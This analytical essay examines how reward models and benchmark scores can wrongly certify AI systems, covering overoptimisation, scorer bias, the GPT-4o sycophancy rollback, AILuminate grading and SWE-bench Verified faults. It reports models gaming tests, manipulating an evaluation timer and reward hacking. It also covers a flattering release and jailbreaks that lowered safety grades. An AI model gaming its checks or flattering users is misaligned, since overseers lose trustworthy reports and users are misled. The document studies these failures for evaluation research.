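Annotators who must choose between two responses have to pick one even if both are terrible. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an "outside option", which lets annotators reject every response. If a prompt $x$ has $J$ responses, the probability that an annotator chooses response $y_i$ is

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

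The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, because the outside option has a reward of zero by definition. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, annotators will reject both about 21% of the time. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the annotators' preference between the responses stays the same, but they reject both 84% of the time. Data on rejections can therefore determine the offset, which ordinary comparisons cannot determine.

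A positive reward now means that an annotator who sees only that response is more likely to accept it than to reject it. The share of a system's responses with positive rewards is therefore also meaningful, when it would otherwise depend on arbitrary offsets. A positive average reward is less informative. If nine responses have rewards of −0.5 and one has a reward of 9, the average is 0.45 even though nine of the ten are unacceptable.

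Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated annotators. A small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score from −1 to 1, with any positive score counting as acceptable. The simulated annotators chose according to these scores plus random noise, and the reward model learned from 10,000 of their choices. In the test, a baseline rule generated 32 continuations of each prompt, took the one with the highest reward, and accepted it if that reward was positive. A stricter rule generated up to two batches of 16 and required a reward above 0.60 after the first batch or 0.75 after the second.

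| | Baseline rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable but accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 336 |

(The counts add up to 2,000 for each rule, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.)

With a threshold of zero, the reward model accepted 95% of the acceptable continuations but also about 54% of the unacceptable ones. These false acceptances occurred partly because choosing the highest-reward continuation out of 32 favours those that the reward model overrates. With only one continuation per prompt, there were 104 false acceptances instead of 210.

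The stricter rule reduced false acceptances by 70%, the paper's headline result, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable continuations. Raising the threshold on an ordinary score also trades false acceptances for false rejections. Rho and Lee did not compare their reward model with a Bradley–Terry model whose threshold they had fitted to the same data, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the outside option itself helped. The simulated annotators also applied the same standard to every prompt, whereas Rho and Lee expect real annotators to be stricter about factual questions than about creative ones.

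I think the idea is still good for certification, since a threshold of zero at least has an interpretation people can check.

### Equally good answers and justified refusals

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models handle questions with several equally good answers, using 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The 21 leading models, some of them language models acting as judges, got between 67 and 91 out of 100. The model with the best overall result got 81 on these questions.

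These marks combine two requirements, so they don't give a rate of false rejections. A threshold can reject correct answers even when the reward model has a perfect mark. For example, a model could give "red" 3, "green" 2.5 and the incorrect "brown" 1, which satisfies both requirements, but a threshold of 2.75 would reject "green".

RewardBench 2 also has 450 safety prompts, where the reward model has to pick one justified refusal over three harmful answers. The 21 leading models did so in 88% to 97% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

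But a threshold doesn't compare a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt. It compares the system's average with a fixed number, and refusals may have low rewards even when they rank first. Suppose 20% of the test prompts are harmful requests, and the reward model gives refusals −1 and harmful answers −3:

| | Reward on harmless prompts | Reward on harmful prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
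| System that refuses harmful requests | 2.0 | −1 | 1.40 |
| System that complies with them | 2.6 | −3 | 1.48 |

A threshold of 1.45 rejects the first system and certifies the second, even though the reward model ranks every refusal correctly. If the target is to refuse harmful requests, both decisions are wrong. RewardBench 2 measures choices between responses and doesn't show how often a threshold misjudges a whole system in this way.

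### Length, wording and language

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the style of a conversation changes. They started with pairs of a better and a worse response and calculated each reward model's confidence in the better one, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability that it wins. Then they altered the prompts or responses and calculated the confidence again. Their effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. On ordinary chat prompts, the 26 reward models gave these results:

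| Change | Models with a significant drop | Effect sizes of those drops |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the responses | 22 | 0.14–0.74 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Adding an irrelevant web link to the prompt | 13 | 0.21–0.53 |
| Restructuring the responses with Markdown formatting | 9 | 0.16–0.91 |
| Making the responses longer | 4 | 0.16–0.77 |

Longer responses lowered the confidence of four reward models but raised that of several others, with an effect size of −0.38 in one case. The reward models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat or safety prompts, including prompts that call for a refusal.

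The effect sizes don't show how many good responses these changes would push below a threshold, because each effect size measures the gap between two responses that both changed. Suppose translation lowers the better response's reward from 3 to 1 and the worse one's from 1 to −1. The gap is still 2 and the confidence is still 88%, so *Reward Auditor* would find no problem, but a threshold of 2 now rejects the better response. Confidence can also fall because the worse response's reward rises, which leaves the better one above the threshold.

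Some of the lost confidence may also be justified, because a careless synonym can make a correct answer wrong. Zang and colleagues intended their style changes to preserve meaning, but they later describe synonyms and translation as altering the semantic core of a response.

Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train language models, once with the altered style and once without. Reward models with larger drops in confidence tended to produce language models that were harmed more by the altered training, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is evidence about whole systems, but it concerns the use of a reward model in training, so it doesn't show that an evaluator with the same reward model would reject a good system.

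### Dialect

Reward models can also treat populations of speakers differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and matching texts in White Mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts lower than their counterparts.

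A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (2026), found a less uniform pattern. It measured the reward for a text in Standard American English minus the reward for its counterpart in African American Vernacular English. If only the content mattered, this gap would be zero on average. Eight of the ten reward models had a significant gap, and for every model the favoured dialect varied by task. The gap also depended on the starting model. One developer's reward model had an average gap of +0.41 when built on a base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when built on an instruction-tuned version. For two answers to the same prompt, a lead of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance of being preferred.

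Words that occurred only in the dialect versions scored higher than words that occurred only in the standard versions, so individual words don't explain the gap in any simple way.

Both studies measured bias on texts. To estimate the effect on a system, suppose a fraction $f$ of its responses have a feature that lowers their reward by $g$ on average. The system's average reward then falls by $fg$. With a gap of 0.41, a system that always writes in the dialect loses 0.41, and one that uses it in a tenth of its responses loses 0.041. The threshold wrongly rejects a good system that would otherwise have passed by less than this loss. Because the gap changes direction between tasks, the same system could fail on one set of prompts and gain an undeserved advantage on another.

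### Majority preferences

Annotators may also disagree about what a good answer is. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reward favours the majority's preferences, especially if developers give more weight to annotators who agree with the others. In their hypothetical example, annotators in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful, while annotators in Tokyo find it impolite.

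Suppose 80 of 100 annotators give direct answers 1 and indirect answers 0, and the other 20 do the reverse. With equal weights, indirect answers get an average reward of 0.2. If we instead weight each annotator by the share of annotators with the same preference, the majority's total weight is $80 \times 0.8 = 64$ and the minority's is $20 \times 0.2 = 4$, so the average reward for indirect answers falls to 4/68, or about 0.06.

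A system that writes indirect answers for the people who like them would score 0.06 while satisfying all of its users. Rejecting it is a false rejection if the certificate is about satisfying the system's own users. If the certificate is about the average preference of all 100 annotators, the system's score should be 0.2, and most thresholds would rightly reject it. Developers can avoid the drop from 0.2 to 0.06 by weighting all annotators equally, but a system made for the minority would still need a reward model trained on the minority's preferences, or a separate threshold.

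## Experiments with systems optimised against the scorer

A threshold may work well until developers train or select their systems to pass it. Suppose that longer answers are usually more complete, so a reward model learns to give them higher rewards. A threshold on that reward will pick out good answers fairly well if the developers have never seen the scorer. But if a developer trains a system to raise its reward, its answers will keep getting longer, even after extra length stops improving them. The reward can keep rising because the reward model had no answers of that length in its training data and extends the pattern it learned from shorter ones.

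Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and mention that they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Researchers had often noticed such effects, but measuring them takes many human labels.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a model instead of labellers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard and treated its score as true quality. A language model generated 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy learned from the gold model as an ordinary reward model learns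 from its labellers, but checking true quality now cost almost nothing.

They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning (as in RLHF). In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. The method needs no training and, as Liu and colleagues point out, works with almost any model, so any developer with access to a scorer can use it.

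To measure how far a system had moved from the starting model, they used the same KL divergence as the penalty in RLHF. For best-of-$n$ it has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 0 for one response, about 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. Write $d$ for its square root, and shift the gold scores so that the starting model averages 0. The average gold score then followed these curves:

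$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With both methods, quality first rises and then falls. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting model's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to $n = 60{,}000$.

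Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and produced better gold scores. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons made a difference, but going through the same ones four times did not. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

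The KL penalty had no more effect on quality than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, an evaluator still has to ask where training stopped, even when the developer used the penalty.

### The same threshold on both sides of the peak

Made-up constants show what such a curve does to a certificate. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, let the proxy score equal $d$, and say that a system meets the target if its gold score is at least 0.8. (In the experiments, proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line was not an accurate fit.)

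| Responses per prompt ($n$) | Proxy score | Gold score | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | yes |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | yes |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 | no |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 | no |

An evaluator who tried a threshold of 1.1 on the first four systems would find no errors, but the same threshold certifies the last two, which miss the target. Raising the threshold to 3 adds errors, because it rejects all three good systems and still certifies the last two.

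The evaluator could add an upper limit and certify only proxy scores between 1.1 and 2.9. That works for this table, but it requires knowing where the peak is, which depends on the size of the proxy and the method of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the peak's position must also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. An upper limit would also reject a system that really is better and therefore scores 3.2.

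A limit on distance from the starting model has a similar problem. Reinforcement learning moves much further from that model than best-of-$n$ does for the same improvement, so a single limit can't suit both methods. Their gold scores were more similar when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Best-of-$n$ selection can be erratic on a single prompt in ways that averages don't show. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 responses, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A proxy-score threshold of 0.5 would reject the first answer and accept the second.

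### The gold standard is also a model

The response selected from 30,000 was about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the sponge answer. The gold model was therefore wrong about this riddle, and its mistake appears in the experiment's results as an improvement in true quality.

Gao and colleagues call this kind of gap the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, for example when labellers choose answers that only look right. That second mismatch matters for real systems, as OpenAI found when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If so, optimising against a proxy would do less visible damage than if people judged the results.

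*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern using a different measure of quality, how often GPT-4 preferred the results. The experiments used methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the formula's logarithm. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

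GPT-4 is still a model, so a stronger test needs a target that no model has to judge.

### Correct answers as the target

Mathematics and programming problems offer such a target, because a program can check the answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored every response with six reward models from the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. For each $n$, they repeatedly drew $n$ responses, selected the one with the highest reward and checked whether it was correct.

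As $n$ grew, accuracy kept improving in some settings, levelled off in others, and rose and then fell in the rest. If a perfect selector had picked from the same responses, accuracy would have risen quickly, so the language models were producing correct answers that the reward models failed to select.

Yano and colleagues explain the difference by how the rewards are spread. Correct responses had higher rewards on average, but the rewards of incorrect responses often varied more. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong responses. The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The mean matters most for small $n$ and the standard deviation for large $n$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the best wrong response catches up with the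 best correct one at about

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This number is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If correct responses score 1 point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong responses have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 responses. If the standard deviation for wrong responses is 1.3, it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 it comes at about 270,000, which few developers would ever draw. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pairs could therefore behave very differently when used to select among many responses.

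The same calculation applies to a threshold on single responses. Take the case with a standard deviation of 1.5, put the means at 1 and 0, and let half of all responses be wrong:

| Threshold | Correct responses that pass | Wrong responses that pass | Share of wrong responses among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.38% | 74% |

A strict threshold is less reliable here than a lenient one, even though no error is heavy-tailed and correct responses score higher on average.

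Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the rewards, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct responses, and stops drawing once $n$ passes the estimated turning point. They tested it with the reward model that showed the most hacking. Where accuracy would have fallen, the rule gave better results than ordinary best-of-$n$ and used fewer responses. Where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not improve it. The rule does not need to be given the correct answers, but its assumption fails when the reward model gives wrong answers higher rewards on average.

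### Is the fall inevitable?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall in quality an "inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-$n$. But their theorem shows only that quality has at most one turning point, so it can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

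Even that is too strong as stated, because the theorem allows any relation between the proxy score and true quality. Suppose the responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are good, those between the 90th and 99th are bad, the top 1% are good, and everything below the 50th percentile is bad. Best-of-$n$ returns a good response with probability

$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 41% for $n=1$, 63% for $n=3$, 30% for $n=20$ and 99% for $n=500$. Quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-$n$, the claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that condition, a developer who stops at the first decline may stop too early, and one who sees steady improvement up to $n = 1{,}000$ can't rule out a later fall.

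Khalaf and colleagues also repeated Gao's experiment with small models. Their gold standard was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% of the labels noisy in some settings. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward again rose and then fell.

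As a remedy, they tested soft best-of-$n$, which picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy reward. The choice is random at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-$n$ as $\lambda$ grows. In a simpler experiment with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more responses per draw, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires true scores for a sample of responses, which a developer could also use to check the proxy.

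*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar test on models that control robots. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. Soft selection helped only modestly in a test with 75 candidates and 60 test cases, each repeated ten times. No single setting was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding safety constraint violations under every type of scorer error.

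A penalty on unusual responses did better in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The method trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where the second network predicts badly, the response is probably unlike the typical ones, and the method subtracts a penalty from its reward. Ordinary best-of-$n$ showed the usual rise and fall, but quality with the penalty kept improving as $n$ grew. So more selection need not lower quality if the scorer distrusts its own scores in the right places. (A certifier who used such a penalty would have to accept that it can also mark down a good system for writing in an unusual way.)

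### Several scorers at once

Another defence is to require a system to pass several scorers. If three scorers each accept 10% of bad systems and their errors are independent, only one bad system in a thousand passes all three, but if their errors are identical, 10% still pass.

The same holds for an average of scores. If each of $k$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

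$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to 52% of a single scorer's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 41%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's responses, the gain from optimising the proxy carries over to the true reward. This supports averaging, but averaging brings the proxy closer to the true reward only as far as the scorers' errors cancel.

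Developers can also combine an ensemble's scores more cautiously. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two methods that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023. One uses the lowest score from any member, and the other lowers the reward when members disagree. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments have shown that such cautious methods can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when labels are noisy. Ensembles were also more robust when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Even then, all members shared some failures, which optimisation could exploit.

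In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models graded solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a model was trained on their combined grade. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined grade kept rising, as had happened with a single grader. Combining graders made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Because GSM8K has known answers, the fall in accuracy can't be due to an error in a gold model.

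The model still passes any threshold on the combined grade that it passed earlier in training, when it was more accurate. This is the same problem as in the table of made-up constants, with real accuracy as the target.

Systems with no useful ability have also obtained high marks from automatic judges.

### Rewards from tests and programs

Developers might avoid the errors of a learned reward model by using a verifiable reward, which a program computes, such as whether code passes its tests. The test itself can still have errors, as with the prime-number test that a useless program could pass.

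*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 primary studies, collects examples from large models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported cases in which models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or manipulated the evaluation's timer instead of doing the task. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases. These reports are useful because people can inspect both the scoring environment and the exploit, but Ulurmak and Kurban caution that they don't show how common such behaviour is.

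Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a comparison within one model family. On a benchmark for reward hacking with tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model tuned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Of these results, this is the closest to production training, but the benchmark tested finished models, so it didn't measure how often R1-Zero exploited its rewards during training. Ulurmak and Kurban call the comparison suggestive and warn against inferring a general effect of scale from such rates.

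Performance can decline after training on verifiable rewards without any hacking. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the observation that such training can lower the quality of best-of-$n$ for large $n$. One possible cause is that training makes a model's answers more alike, so further attempts add little to the first. The paper proposes training the model directly for the best of several attempts, and reports that this works on coding tasks.

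### What should count as evidence

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, treats Gao's curves as evidence that reward hacking is a structural instability of training on proxies. Ulurmak and Kurban take the more careful view that stronger optimisation can expose a proxy's errors or improve the target, and that researchers have to measure which happens.

They also state that it would count against a claim of overoptimisation if stronger optimisation raised both the proxy and an independently measured target, across random seeds and changes of conditions that the researchers chose in advance. The target measure must not reuse the proxy's test items, judge or reward model, since shared errors could make the two agree. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because the target measure may be noisy.

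In some settings tested by Yano and colleagues, accuracy kept rising with $n$, which by this standard is evidence against any claim that optimisation always ends in decline. They measured correctness, which doesn't depend on a reward model. Gao's curves also show proxy and gold scores rising together at first. This is encouraging but limited evidence for certification, because a threshold has to withstand whatever amount of optimisation a developer applies, and an experiment covers only the amounts the researchers tried.

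Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish four levels of evidence, of which only the last two support claims about causes. The weakest is a symptom, such as disagreement among judges. The next is an association between the symptom and repeated selection of models. At the third level, researchers change the amount of optimisation themselves and observe both proxy and target. At the fourth, they also explain how the change affects behaviour, and the explanation holds up under competing tests.

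The experiments by Gao and colleagues reach the third level for their gold model, since they varied the optimisation and measured both scores. They also ruled out normally distributed noise as the sole cause of the decline. If quality and noise are independent and both normal, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier result on light tails, and each point of proxy gain brings an expected true gain of

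$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of every gain is real. Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, but they did not test this separately.

Poor results after reinforcement learning don't prove that the scorer was wrong either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$ but can give worse results in RLHF than a less accurate one. A fall in quality under best-of-$n$ is therefore more direct evidence of ranking errors than a poor training result.

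An evaluator can use best-of-$n$ to test a threshold before relying on it. The evaluator takes a system whose quality is known, uses the certifying scorer to select the highest-scoring of $n$ responses for $n = 1$, 10, 100 and 1,000, and has people or a reliable program check the selected responses at each $n$. If the proxy score rises past the threshold while the checked quality falls below the target, a developer could obtain a false certificate in the same way, without training anything.

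## Scores used to release, grade and classify real systems

Developers rarely publish a cut-off as explicit as $\tau$, but they do use common scores to release, grade and rank systems. Most detailed accounts of these decisions cover scores that visibly failed. They show how a threshold can be wrong but not how often, because few people write up the scores that worked, and hardly anyone learns of a good system that was held back because of its score.

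### An update that passed its tests and flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

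Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed test sets, checked its safety, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to two versions. Results on the test sets were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' subjective doubts and released the model because of the users' response.

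The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The proxy here was a set of test results and user ratings. The target was the behaviour that OpenAI describes in its public Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The release was therefore a false certificate, although people made the decision without applying a fixed threshold.

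The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this fault because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in the test. If users rate flattery more highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in a test based on ratings.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. These extra conditions can prevent false certificates, but they can also block good updates. How many they would block depends on how often expert testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

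### AILuminate, a common grading scheme

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from many developers, made by MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and privacy. The official test has 1,000 secret prompts for each category, and developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. Some prompts are direct requests for harmful content, and others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

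The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of language models labels each answer as violating the benchmark's rules or not. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these models on answers that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their labels, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot weren't perfectly safe.

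A system's score is its percentage of violating answers. Most grades depend on how this score compares with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference rate |
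| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference rate is 2%, a chatbot can give almost 360 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts and still be graded Good. If a later reference has a rate of 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2% drops from Good to Fair. A grade of Good is therefore relative to the safest small open models of the day.

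MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as both a competitive level of safety and the *minimum acceptable* level. The ratio supports the first description. The second would require an argument that the reference system is acceptably safe. MLCommons states that the benchmark doesn't guarantee any system's safety, yet Ghosh and colleagues say that the overall grade should help non-experts decide whether to release or buy a system. People who use the grade that way are treating it as a threshold.

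MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. GPT-4o's grade of Good didn't cover its sycophantic update, because MLCommons treats a changed system as a new one. Retesting might not have caught the problem either, since none of the benchmark's 12 categories covers flattery.

### What evaluator errors do to the grades

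Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. MLCommons tuned the evaluators to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues say this affects the grades much less than the scores, because the same evaluators also overstate the reference system's violations.

The errors don't fully cancel, though. Suppose the evaluators catch every violation but also flag 3% of harmless answers (a made-up rate):

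| System | True rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4% | 1.00 | Good | 6.9% | 1.00 | Good |
| A | 1% | 0.25 | Very Good | 4.0% | 0.58 | Good |
| B | 12% | 3.00 | Poor | 14.6% | 2.13 | Fair |

The false alarms bring both ratios closer to 1, so the grade is too low for A, the safer chatbot, and too high for B, the more dangerous one. A buyer who required Very Good would wrongly reject A, and one who required Fair would wrongly accept B. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error for one system can span several grades.

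The top grade, Excellent, has a separate problem because it uses an absolute limit. If the evaluators wrongly flag 3% of harmless answers, a chatbot that never broke the rules would have a measured violation rate of 3%, thirty times the limit. Even a perfect chatbot can reliably get the grade only if the evaluators flag fewer than one harmless answer in 1,000. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system reached Excellent in two rounds of testing. The systems may not have been safe enough, but the evaluators' false alarms could produce the same result.

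A chatbot could also earn a high grade by avoiding hazardous answers while producing nothing helpful. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility but expects such systems to be rare. The grade would be correct if the target is avoiding hazards, but misleading to a buyer who wants a helpful chatbot.

The standard grades also do not cover expert attackers. In a later test, MLCommons used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades than before, and that the average safety score fell by almost 20 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that the frontier models rated well in normal use but did worse under attack.

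This doesn't refute the original grades, because Ghosh and colleagues had said that the prompts represented naive and moderately knowledgeable users, and that experts would get far more violations. They also mention a preliminary study in which an automated tool raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps by adapting its prompts to the model under attack. A grade for ordinary misuse becomes a false certificate when somebody takes it as evidence of resistance to such attacks.

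### Correct code that fails and remembered code that passes

AILuminate needs evaluators because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A computer can run tests on code, but the tests may be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. It contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model gets the existing code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark to remove faulty ones.

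Many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
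| Tests require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another problem, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

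The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because o3 found them difficult. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. A model that solved every problem as described, but met none of the unstated requirements, would then score about 84%, which is above the highest score OpenAI mentions, 80.9%. A threshold of 85% would reject that model. A model could pass only by meeting some of the unstated requirements, through guesswork or prior exposure to them.

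Some models could supply details that the problem descriptions left out. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

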